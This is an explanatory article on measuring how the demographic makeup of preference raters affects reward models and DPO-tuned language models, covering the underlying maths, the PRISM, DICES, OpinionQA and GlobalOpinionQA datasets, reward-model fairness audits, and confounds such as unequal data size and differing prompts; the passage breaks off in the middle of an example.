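# Training models on the preferences of separate demographic groups to measure rater-pool effects

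## How a model is trained on one group's preferences, and which datasets allow it

Researchers train models on the preferences of separate demographic groups to find out how much a language model's behavior depends on who judged its training answers. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. People called raters then read candidate answers and mark the better ones, and developers train the model further to make answers of that kind more likely. The raters for a given model make up its rater pool. If raters from different countries, age groups or political camps prefer different answers, the choice of pool could affect how the model behaves. To test this, a researcher splits the judgments by one such trait, trains a separate model on each part and compares the results.

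### Early evidence about raters

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which tuned a model to write summaries, included an optional, anonymous survey of its raters. They came from a range of backgrounds but were more likely to be White and American. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions. The team hired about 40 contractors, and 19 of them answered a survey. Just over half of the 19 gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian and just under a third as White. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest nationalities, at 22% each. Nearly three quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or older, and about nine in ten had a university degree. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to this group and to themselves, and did not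 claim to have captured human values in general.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" reports an early test of whether raters are interchangeable. The researchers divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models (models that predict which answer a rater will prefer) on four groups at a time, and checked the predictions on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the raters left out and 72.4% for the raters in the training data. The gap is small, but the raters had all passed a screening test that selected partly for agreement with the researchers, so it gives little idea of how much religious and secular people, for example, would differ.

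The best-known evidence that rater pools may influence models comes from Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023). *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* put US opinion-poll questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, then compared the probabilities each model gave to the answer options with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Models without feedback tuning came closest to moderates and people on low incomes. OpenAI's tuned models came closest to liberals, the well educated and the well paid, but AI21's tuned model did not shift this way.

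OpenAI's tuned text-davinci-003 matched both very conservative people and liberals less closely than the untuned davinci did, but the drop was smaller for liberals. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the score fell from 0.772 to 0.661 for very conservative people and from 0.774 to 0.721 for liberals.

The profile that Santurkar and colleagues found resembles that of the raters in the InstructGPT survey, which included nobody over 65, a group whose opinions all nine models matched poorly. But they warned against inferring the raters from the model, because OpenAI had not published the data or described the workforce behind its production systems. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, tested an Anthropic model whose human feedback came mainly from North Americans. Its answers were closest to those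 of people in the USA, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Yet when they varied the amount of feedback training, they found no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. Comparing finished models cannot show whether raters cause these resemblances, because the models differ in much besides their raters.

### From a judgment to a reward model

Suppose the prompt is "Does God exist?" One candidate answer lays out arguments on both sides and another declines to discuss religion. A rater picks the answer with the arguments. A preference pair records this choice as the prompt $x$, the chosen answer $y_w$ (w for winner) and the rejected answer $y_l$ (l for loser). Raters often rank more than two answers at once. Ouyang and colleagues asked theirs to rank between four and nine. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so one prompt could yield from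 six to 36 pairs.

A reward model turns such pairs into scores. It is usually a language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, which puts the probability that a rater prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big).$$

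The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters, written $\phi$, so as to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice that means minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

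where $D$ is the set of preference pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. If the model at first scores the argued answer 0.4 and the refusal 1.0, it gives the rater's actual choice a probability of 35%, and the loss on that pair is 1.04. Once training has turned the deficit into a lead of 1.2 points, the probability is 77% and the loss 0.26.

In an invented example, two groups judge the same two answers, and 80% of group A but only 40% of group B prefer the answer that gives arguments. With enough data, the loss is lowest when the score gap equals the natural logarithm of the odds, so a reward model trained on group A alone would score that answer 1.39 higher than the other, and one trained on group B alone would score it 0.41 lower. If the two groups' judgments are pooled in equal numbers, 60% favor that answer, and a model trained on them would score it 0.41 higher. The pooled model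 ranks the answers as group A does, and its output doesn't show that most of group B would rank them the other way. Real data have fewer judgments per comparison. In InstructGPT's case, a single rater judged most comparisons, so a reward model has to estimate such shares from similar pairs.

The loss depends only on the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, so adding ten points to the score of every answer doesn't change it. Two group-trained reward models can therefore be compared by their rankings and by the probabilities they assign to a choice, but not by their raw scores.

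### From a judgment to a tuned language model

A reward model scores answers but does not write them. To train a chatbot with one, Ouyang and colleagues used reinforcement learning. The language model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and repeated updates to the language model raised the scores, with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that uses an algebraic result to train the language model without a reward model.

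Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a language model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it was before preference tuning. Reinforcement learning looks for the model with the highest average reward minus $\beta$ times its divergence from the reference, where $\beta$ is a positive number that sets the price of straying. The best possible solution has a known form:

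$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

In words, the ideal model takes the reference model's probabilities and raises those of high-scoring answers. $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one; it runs over every possible answer, which makes it very expensive to estimate. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

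Because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, the awkward $Z(x)$ appears on both sides and cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself, whose parameters are $\theta$. Let $q_\theta(x,y)$ be the ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which is how many times as probable the answer is now as it was under the reference model. The loss is then

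$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log q_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta \log q_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

This is the reward-model loss with the score replaced by a measure of how much the answer's probability has changed since tuning began, as a ratio of its current value to its starting value. When the model starts out as a copy of the reference, both ratios are 1 and the loss on every pair is 0.69, regardless of who judged it. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and, later in training, the argued answer is 7.4 times as probable as it was at the start and the refusal 0.37 times, the two terms are 0.2 and −0.1. The model then assigns a probability of 57% to the rater's choice, and the loss falls to 0.55.

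Each update makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected answer less probable, with the most weight on pairs the model still ranks wrongly. A rater who preferred the refusal would have pushed the model in the opposite direction. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) repeats the derivation and describes the method as simpler to implement and more stable in training, which helps when training one model per group.

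The derivation works best when the reference model could have written the candidate answers. Where other models wrote them, Rafailov and colleagues advise first training the reference model on the chosen answers. If a researcher does this separately for each group, each group has a different reference model, and its raters' choices affect both that model and the preference training that follows.

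### What counts as a rater-pool effect

The rater-pool effect is the difference in behaviour between two models that differ only in who judged the training answers. In symbols, let group $g$ supply the training set

$$D_g = \{(x_i, a_i, b_i, \ell_i^{g})\}_{i=1}^{N},$$

in which $x_i$ is a prompt, $a_i$ and $b_i$ are two candidate answers, $\ell_i^{g}$ is the label recording which of the two a rater from group $g$ preferred, and $N$ is the number of pairs. Let $T$ be a fixed training procedure that starts from a fixed base model, and let $B$ be any measure of behaviour, such as how often a model refuses a request. The effect of swapping group 1 for group 2 is $B(T(D_1)) - B(T(D_2))$. Everything except the labels carries over from one training set to the other: the prompts, the answers, the number of pairs, the base model and the training settings.

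A rater-pool effect is narrower than the difference between a model trained on women's data and one trained on men's data. If women and men wrote their own prompts and tended to ask about different topics, the two models could differ even if all the raters would have judged every answer the same way. That difference does result from who took part, but it comes from the prompts, so a developer could remove it by using a different set of prompts with the same raters.

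A base model that leans liberal may well still lean liberal after tuning on either group's preferences. Because both group-trained models start from the same base model, subtracting one model's results from the other's largely removes this lean, although the size of the rater-pool effect may still vary between base models. The lean remains when someone compares a single finished model with opinion polls and attributes the result to its raters.

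Ouyang and colleagues listed the people besides the raters who influenced InstructGPT. The researchers wrote the rating instructions and settled edge cases with the raters in a shared chat room, and OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts. A clean experiment keeps these influences constant. It also has to allow for chance, because two training runs rarely produce identical models. The random-split control does this by assigning raters to groups at random.

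### The datasets

This kind of experiment needs a record of who made each judgment, which many preference datasets lack. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links each rating to a detailed profile of the participant. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) does something similar for judgments of chatbot safety. Two other datasets hold answers to opinion polls. Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA to study US groups, and Durmus and colleagues built its international counterpart, GlobalOpinionQA. Of the four, PRISM is the only one that contains comparisons of model answers and the only one without a common set of items for everyone to judge.

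| Dataset | Who took part | What they judged | Shared items? | Traits recorded | Route to preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Kirk and colleagues | 1,500 English-speaking online workers, born in 75 countries | Up to four answers at a time, from a set of 21 language models | No; participants wrote their own prompts | Age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment, marital status, English proficiency, countries of birth and residence | Higher-scored answer chosen, lower-scored answer rejected |
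| DICES, Aroyo and colleagues | DICES-990: 173 raters in the US and India. DICES-350: 123 raters in the US | Safety of a chatbot's last reply, in 990 and 350 conversations | Yes; in DICES-990 each rater saw only a subset | Gender, race or ethnicity, age group; also country in DICES-990 | None direct; the researcher must supply a second answer |
| OpinionQA, Santurkar and colleagues | US adults in 15 Pew polls, about 2,500 to 10,200 per poll | 1,498 multiple-choice poll questions | Yes, within a poll | Twelve traits, among them party, ideology, religion, income, race, age and sex | Option more popular in the group chosen, less popular option rejected |
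| GlobalOpinionQA, Durmus and colleagues | Respondents to two cross-national surveys | 2,556 multiple-choice poll questions | Yes, where a country has answers to the question | Country only | As for OpinionQA, with countries as groups |

For the **PRISM** dataset, Kirk and colleagues recruited participants through the crowdwork site Prolific in late 2023 and asked each to have six conversations with language models: two on any topic, two on something that mattered to the participant's values, and two on something controversial in the participant's community. The participant typed an opening prompt, saw up to four answers from different models, and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show the number. In later turns, the participant chose between two answers from the model whose opening answer they had rated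 highest. These two answers tended to be more alike than the opening ones. Instructions to the models limited answers to 50 words so that length would not sway the ratings.

Kirk and colleagues chose scores because one can turn scores into rankings but not the reverse. The conversion requires deciding how to treat near-ties, since 71 against 70 is hardly a preference. They used a tie threshold of five points when they ranked the models. Four scored answers give at most six pairs, so the 8,011 opening prompts yield at most about 48,000 pairs. A group of 300 participants, at the average of 5.3 conversations each, would supply roughly 1,600 opening prompts, compared with the 33,000 prompts Ouyang and colleagues had for their reward model.

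PRISM's sample includes census-matched groups for the UK and the US, but overall it skews White, Western and educated. The participant profile has no question on party or ideology, so researchers can split the data by politics only by inferring political views from what participants wrote about their values.

The conversations in **DICES** come from people who were trying to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Raters answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to questions about whether the last reply contained harmful content, bias, misinformation, political statements or policy violations. A "yes" to any question made the overall rating unsafe. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models simulate human behaviour, reproduces one of the milder items, in which a user says they are fine and the chatbot replies that they don't have to talk to it if they don't want to.

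In DICES-350 every rater judged every conversation, so all groups rated the same items, as the definition of a rater-pool effect requires. But the groups are small. Aroyo and colleagues dropped 19 raters for careless work, and the remaining 104 were 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial people.

The larger obstacle is that a rating of "unsafe" applies to one answer, while both training losses need two answers to the same prompt. A safe reply from one conversation can't be paired with an unsafe reply from another, because the prompts differ and the term $Z(x)$ no longer cancels. A researcher can write or generate a second reply for each conversation, but the raters will not have seen it. Alternatively, the researcher can prompt the model to judge the conversation, with "safe" and "unsafe" as the two candidate answers. This uses the ratings as they are, but it trains the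 model to judge replies as the group does, which is a different skill from writing replies the group would like.

OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA are both built from surveys. OpinionQA uses Pew's US panel, which recruits from a random sample of postal addresses and lends tablets to households without internet access, so it includes people who rarely turn up on crowdwork sites. It also records respondents' party and ideology. GlobalOpinionQA combines 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys with 353 from the World Values Survey. It stores only the share of each country's respondents who chose each option, so it cannot be used to separate women from men, or old from young, within a country.

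To make preference pairs, the researcher uses the poll question as the prompt and two of its options as the candidate answers. For example, one question in GlobalOpinionQA asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. In Russia, 83% chose the economy, so that option is labelled "chosen" when training a model on Russian answers. In the USA, 41% chose the economy, so democracy would probably be labelled "chosen" instead. If the researcher always gives that label to the country's most popular option, the training data won't distinguish a 41% minority from a 1% minority. Sampling the labels in proportion to each option's share of the answers preserves this difference.

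Either way, a pollster wrote the "answers", which are only a few words long, and no respondent was asked what a chatbot should say. Santurkar and colleagues left open whether opinions measured by multiple choice carry over to the free text that people get from a language model. Anyone who trains a model on poll options has to show that these opinions carry over before making claims about a chatbot's replies.

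## How far groups of raters disagree, and whose judgments existing reward models match

Swapping one group of raters for another can change a model only if the groups judge some answers differently. Researchers can measure that disagreement by having people from several groups judge the same material, without training a model for each group. They can also check whose judgments an existing reward model's scores match.

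### Disagreement about the same answers

In one DICES conversation, a user suggests looking for the lynching tree, and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Of the 104 US raters who judged the exchange, 61 called it unsafe and 35 called it safe. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) breaks the ratings down by group. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% called the exchange unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Women and men were much closer, at 61% and 55%. With groups this small, the gap between Black and White raters has a standard error of about 14 points. The researchers also picked this conversation as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of the typical gap.

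Homan and colleagues estimated typical gaps between groups by fitting multilevel models to 252 raters' judgments of 1,340 conversations. These models predict a rating from the rater's traits, with a separate baseline for every rater and every conversation. The baselines reduce the chance of mistaking the effect of one unusually harsh rater or one very offensive conversation for a group difference.

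Ethnicity on its own made little clear difference. With other traits held constant, the estimated chance of an "unsafe" rating was below 12.5% for White, East Asian, Black, South Asian, Indigenous and Latine raters. For gender, there was an estimated 89% probability that some difference exists but only a 38% probability that it is large. Combinations of traits mattered more. East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White men or women to report a problem. Indigenous raters, of whom there were only ten, reacted most strongly to severity. Their chance of an "unsafe" rating rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, compared with a rise of 11 points for White raters.

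The age effect was stronger, at about 35% fewer "safe" ratings for each step between generations, with a 94% probability of being large. Homan and colleagues contradict themselves about its direction. They report in their results section that older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings, but write in their discussion that younger raters gave more "unsafe" ones.

The models have no term for country, so they give no effect size for it, even though the raters came from both the US and India. Differences between the countries may be affecting other results. South Asian raters were nearly six times less likely to call a conversation safe in the third round of data collection than in the first, whereas White raters' chance of giving an "unsafe" rating rose only from 7% to 13%. The third round used different conversations, a larger share of them unsafe, and hired raters only in the US. The change among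 South Asian raters could come from the conversations, the individuals hired or where they lived.

DICES consists of attempts to provoke a chatbot, so people may disagree about it more or less than about ordinary requests. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) examines ordinary requests. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four answers. One answer came from Meta's Llama 3.3 model. The researchers had curated the other three so that one was balanced and two leaned toward opposite values.

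Most of these contrasts followed two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, the other from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression. Zhang and colleagues scored each choice 0, 0.5 or 1 along its dimension and averaged each person's scores. In all five countries the averages clustered around "balanced", but a substantial share of people fell into each of the four combinations of values. Knowing a rater's country therefore still leaves much uncertainty about which answer that rater will prefer.

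Zhang and colleagues then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and had GPT-4o judge whether each reply leaned one way or the other from the balanced answer. The judge was right 80% to 91% of the time on hand-labelled answers. In English, nearly all the models' averages lay on the secular-rational, self-expression side. Of the people in the study, 59% leaned further toward tradition or survival than every model on at least one of the two dimensions. This percentage is rough because it compares people's choices among curated answers with a judge's verdicts on free text.

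This uniformity matters for experiments on rater pools because people can't choose an answer they aren't offered. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers from one model, 60% to 80% of the sets contained no answer that leaned traditional, or none that leaned toward survival. Four tuning methods, including DPO, struggled to tune models toward each of the four values using the answers in PRISM, which came from 21 models. All four did better using answers from a single model that had been told to write four answers representing diverse values. That instruction raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and with a survival answer from 30% to 53%.

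The researchers used the same technique to build the Community Alignment dataset, which holds 233,319 comparisons by raters in the five countries. At least ten raters judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers, so the dataset has the shared items that PRISM lacks. If models trained on two groups' preferences turn out alike, the groups may have agreed, or the answers may have been too similar to reveal their disagreement.

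### How much of the variation demographics explain

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured how well a rater's traits predict that rater's judgments. They took ten datasets in which several people had rated the same texts for toxicity, politeness, irony and the like, and fitted to each a regression of the form

$$y_{ij} = \alpha + \beta^{\top} z_i + u_j + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

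Here $y_{ij}$ is rater $i$'s rating of text $j$, $z_i$ is the list of the rater's traits with weights $\beta$, $u_j$ is a baseline for the text, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the residual. Traits accounted for between 0.5% and 10.6% of the total variance. The text usually accounted for far more, since most people agree that some texts, such as those containing racist slurs, are more toxic than others.

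For rater pools, a better denominator is the variation that remains after accounting for the text, because it reflects how much raters of the same text disagree. The last column of the table shows the traits' share divided by this smaller amount.

| What people rated | Traits in the regression | Due to the text | Due to traits | Unexplained | Traits as a share of disagreement about the same text |
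|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social acceptability, volunteers in 87 countries | Demographics | 50.8% | 0.5% | 48.7% | 1.0% |
| Politeness of emails | Demographics | 44.0% | 1.4% | 54.6% | 2.5% |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | Demographics | 29.0% | 2.9% | 68.1% | 4.1% |
| Sentiment of tweets | Demographics, attitudes | 29.3% | 3.6% | 67.1% | 5.1% |
| Irony | Demographics | 19.8% | 9.1% | 71.1% | 11.3% |
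| Toxicity of social media posts | Demographics, attitudes, behavior | 24.3% | 10.6% | 65.1% | 14.0% |
| Social acceptability, mostly US raters | Demographics | 33.5% | 9.7% | 56.8% | 14.6% |

Even by this more generous measure, the traits in the regression leave at least 85% of the disagreement unexplained. Some of that reflects stable personal taste and some is inconsistency, and the regression doesn't separate the two. Traits explained far more, 72% of the variance, when Hu and Collier applied the method to Americans' votes in the 2012 presidential election. That regression included attitudes as well as demographics, and Hu and Collier suggest that polarization has made votes easier to predict.

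DICES has no equally clear figure. In Homan and colleagues' main model without combinations of traits, the predictors other than the individual baselines explained 28% of the variance, but these included the round of data collection, which produced the largest differences.

The regression can also miss differences that would change a reward model. It gives each trait one weight for all texts, so it detects whether a group rates everything more harshly. General harshness cancels out when a reward model learns from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. The model would change if a group objected to different texts than other groups do, but such differences can average out to zero in the regression.

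Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) ran a more flexible test in *Beyond Demographics*. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to predict individual ratings in five datasets, including DICES-350, using the kind of scoring layer found in reward models. Because the model processes the text and the rater's description together, it can learn that a group dislikes particular texts. One version received only the text. Others also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, a number identifying the rater, or both. The researchers trained each version 30 times.

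For raters whose other judgments were in the training data, demographics improved the predictions a little, and each rater's ID number improved them much more. Using both was not substantially better than using the ID number alone. For raters absent from the training data, demographics barely improved on predictions from the text alone.

Orlikowski and colleagues traced the small gain for familiar raters to people whose combination of traits was unique in the test data, so that the description identified the individual. Raters with a common profile showed no consistent gain. The result agrees with an earlier study that Orlikowski led in 2023, but they also cite a conflicting one, *When the majority is wrong* (2023), in which demographics improved predictions and identifying numbers made them worse than using the text alone. All the raters in *Beyond Demographics* were in the US, so the study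 did not test differences between countries.

### How disagreement limits the effect of training

A group-trained model only has to fit the group's overall split, which can differ between groups even when individuals are hard to predict. Suppose 60% of group 1 and 50% of group 2 prefer a certain answer. If the groups are the same size, 55% of all raters prefer it, and the variance of individual choices is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. Each group is 5 points from the overall average, so the difference between groups accounts for 0.05² = 0.0025 of that variance, or about 1%. When two groups are the same size and the overall split is near even, the share of variance explained by group membership is roughly the square of the gap between them, so a 5% share corresponds to a gap of about 22 points.

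The ideal reward gap is the logarithm of the odds, so the reward model that best fits group 1 scores the answer higher than its rival by

$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = 0.41,$$

while for group 2 the ideal gap is $\ln(0.5/0.5) = 0$. If 60% of both groups had preferred the answer, both models would learn a gap of 0.41, and exchanging the raters would change nothing. On items where groups agree, even a perfect experiment with unlimited data will find no rater-pool effect.

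How far a difference of 0.41 changes a chatbot depends on the tuning. Let $p$ be the share of a group that prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$. Putting the ideal reward gap into the formula for the best tuned model gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose the two answers were equally likely before tuning. With $\beta = 1$, a model trained on group 1 picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ 60% of the time and a model trained on group 2 picks it 50% of the time, just as the raters did. With stronger tuning, at $\beta = 0.1$, the models pick $y_1$ 98% and 50% of the time, a 48-point gap compared with 10 points between the raters.

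Training can also erase a difference between groups. If 80% of one group and 75% of another prefer $y_1$, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the models trained on each group both pick it more than 99.9% of the time. The largest effects should therefore appear on questions where the groups' majorities disagree, or where one group is evenly divided. These figures show what could happen with perfect training, but real runs stop short of the ideal solution and use noisy data.

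### Audits of existing reward models

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven open reward models score every answer option for 493 poll questions from OpinionQA. Elle used a softmax to convert the scores for each question into a probability distribution, then compared it with the answers of 60 demographic groups on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (perfect match). The reward models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with incomes under $30,000 also ranked well, while some religious groups and people at the ideological extremes ranked poorly. This is nearly the reverse of the educated, well-paid profile that Santurkar and colleagues found for OpenAI's tuned language models.

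Fit depended more on the reward model than on the group. In a parallel test on PRISM, the match with all participants together ranged from 0.732 for the reward model Beaver to 0.930 for Pythia7B. The order of the groups varied less between models. On OpinionQA, the average rank correlation between models was 0.67, where 1 would mean that every model ordered the groups identically. The correlation was as high as 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for party, but only 0.30 for ethnicity and 0.05 for citizenship.

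Elle also tried steering the reward models toward particular groups by adding a short biography, an instruction or a survey-style question to the prompt. The effects were small, and most models matched the target groups better without the additions.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, ran nine reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on PRISM, a dataset of real judgments of chatbot answers. They turned each participant's scores into pairwise choices. A group's agreement rate is the share of its choices in which the reward model also scored the preferred answer higher. For each of nine attributes, they reported the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates.

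| Attribute | Smallest gap among the nine models | Median gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 points | 10.1 | 16.1 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 | 7.4 | 11.1 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| Location | 2.7 | 5.8 | 8.1 |
| Age | 1.0 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Education | 2.5 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Employment status | 1.3 | 3.6 | 5.3 |
| Marital status | 2.0 | 3.1 | 7.3 |
| Gender | 0.8 | 2.3 | 5.6 |

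The gap between the highest and lowest groups tends to be larger when there are more groups and when the groups are smaller, so it tends to be larger for religion than for gender. A gap of about ten points between religious groups was highly significant for one reward model and not significant for another (p = 0.22). Li and colleagues single out location, ethnicity and religion based on significance. PRISM's participants also differed most along these three attributes when they stated what they value in an answer, such as creativity or safety.

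In a further test without human judgments, Li and colleagues prompted language models such as GPT-4o to answer controversial questions as a member of each group, then scored the answers. Answers in a non-religious voice averaged −6.33, compared with −7.08 for a Muslim voice and −7.23 for a Buddhist one. The scores show a preference among the language models' impressions of these groups, which may be caricatures.

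Their proposed repair, called FaRM, starts from pairs of such replies, $a^1$ and $a^2$, written for different groups and far apart in score. It retrains the reward model to minimise

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r_\phi(x,a^1) - r_\phi(x,a^2))^2\big] + \lambda\,\lVert \phi - \phi_0 \rVert^2,$$

where $\phi_0$ stands for the original parameters and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to hold the model to them. The first term pulls the two scores together and the second limits how much else changes.

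FaRM cut the average agreement gap across the nine attributes from 5.5 to 3.1 points on a reward model built on Llama 3.2. However, the model's scores on the four parts of a standard test fell by between 5 and 11 points, for example from 94.5 to 86.1 on reasoning. Li and colleagues point out that when $\lambda = 0$, a model that gives every answer the same score perfectly satisfies the objective. FaRM adds no new judgments from the groups that the model fits badly, and the gap may have narrowed partly because the model agrees less with groups it used to fit well.

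*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of group fairness that compares scientific authors in eight fields, such as physics and economics, rather than groups of raters. For each field, Song and colleagues collected 2,000 abstracts, paired each with a request to write an abstract for a paper with the same title, and had eight reward models score the abstract as a response. They reasoned that expert abstracts are all of high quality, so a fair model should give every field the same average score.

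Every reward model scored some fields higher than others, with significant differences between 23 to 26 of the 28 possible pairs of fields, depending on the model. The gap between the highest and lowest field, as a percentage of a model's mean score, ranged from 9.8% to 262.9%. These percentages are hard to interpret because a mean near zero inflates them, and one was negative. Song and colleagues conclude that the best reward models are also the fairest, since the top two on a public leaderboard had the smallest percentages. But the top model, Nvidia's Nemotron, had the second-largest differences when they compared the variation between fields with the variation within them.

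A deeper problem is that the fields have different prompts, so the differences the audit found may not affect anyone. Only score gaps between answers to the same prompt matter. A reward model could add three points to every economics abstract's score, and none to any physics abstract's, without misranking any two answers to the same prompt or changing the chatbot that ideal tuning would produce.

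### Other explanations for a poor fit

Li and colleagues suggest that location, ethnicity and religion matter because data labelling is concentrated in a few regions where people speak good English and wages are low, and that gender matters less because the workforce is balanced. Both explanations are conjectures, since they had no records of who supplied the training judgments. For some reward models, a language model supplied the judgments instead of people. Starling, one of the seven that Elle tested, comes from a project on this kind of AI feedback.

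A low agreement rate may also reflect how divided a group is. If a group's members split 60 to 40 on every pair of answers, no reward model that sees only the prompt and the answers can be expected to agree with more than 60% of their choices, even if it was trained on that group alone. For a group that splits 70 to 30, the ceiling is 70%. Most of the gaps in the audit by Li and colleagues are under ten points, so differences in ceiling could account for much of them. PRISM has no shared items, so it can't be used to test this explanation.

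Elle's measure has a similar weakness. A reward model whose scores barely differ assigns nearly equal probability to every poll option, so it best matches groups whose answers are spread evenly. If several models have fairly flat scores, the groups will rank in a similar order for all of them, whoever their raters were. A bias in the underlying language model could also produce similar rankings, and people with low incomes were also among the groups that Santurkar and colleagues' untuned models matched best.

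Two of the reward models that Li and colleagues audited, RM-Mistral-7B and Eurus-RM-7b, share a base model but were trained on different preference data. The gap between religious groups was 14.9 points for RM-Mistral-7B and 9.9 for Eurus-RM-7b, and the gaps between locations were 8.1 and 5.1 points, respectively. The base model can't explain these differences, so the preference data probably contributed. But the two datasets differ in their prompts and answers as well as their judgments, and we can't tell from the audit which of these mattered.

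## What else can make two group-trained models differ

If one model is trained on women's judgments and another on men's, the models may behave differently because the training sets also differ in prompts, answers or size. Any such difference that could explain the result is a confound. A difference in how carefully the two groups judged is also a confound, because it is a real difference between the raters but not in what they value. Two models can also behave differently by chance, even with identical training data.

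### Unequal amounts of data

Suppose group A supplies 6,400 preference pairs and group B supplies 1,600. With 32 pairs per update and one pass through each dataset, A's model gets 200 updates and B's gets 50. Both start as copies of the same reference model, and B's will usually stay closer to it. If the reference model seldom refuses and both groups like refusals equally, A's model will probably refuse more often than B's.

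A few unusual people can also dominate a small group. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, trained models to predict how individuals would rate the toxicity of online comments. The standard deviation of the prediction score was about 0.5 points for the 2,116 men in the sample and 6 to 7.5 points for the 23 non-binary people. Some of that spread comes from the testing, since 23 people also supply few ratings to check the predictions against.

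Going through B's data four times would give both models 200 updates, but the repetition can make the smaller group look more opinionated than it is. If ten raters judged the same two answers and split 6 to 4, the loss on their judgments would be lowest at a score gap of 0.41. If only one of them had judged, the loss would keep falling as the gap widened, so repeated training would push the gap past 0.41. At a gap of 3, the model assigns the preference a probability of 95%.

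Training both models with the same number of raters, pairs per rater and passes through the data controls for differences in the amount of data and training. If the datasets differ in size, the two training runs can have the same number of updates or the same number of passes, but not both. Some experiments instead match how much each model changes during training.

### Different prompts

An example shows how large a false difference self-written prompts, like those in PRISM, can create. Suppose two groups judge identically. Both prefer a hedged answer to a direct one on 70% of political prompts and 20% of practical ones. However, 70% of group A's prompts are political, compared with 30% of group B's. The hedged answer then wins in

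$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 55\%$$

of A's pairs and

$$0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 35\%$$

of B's.

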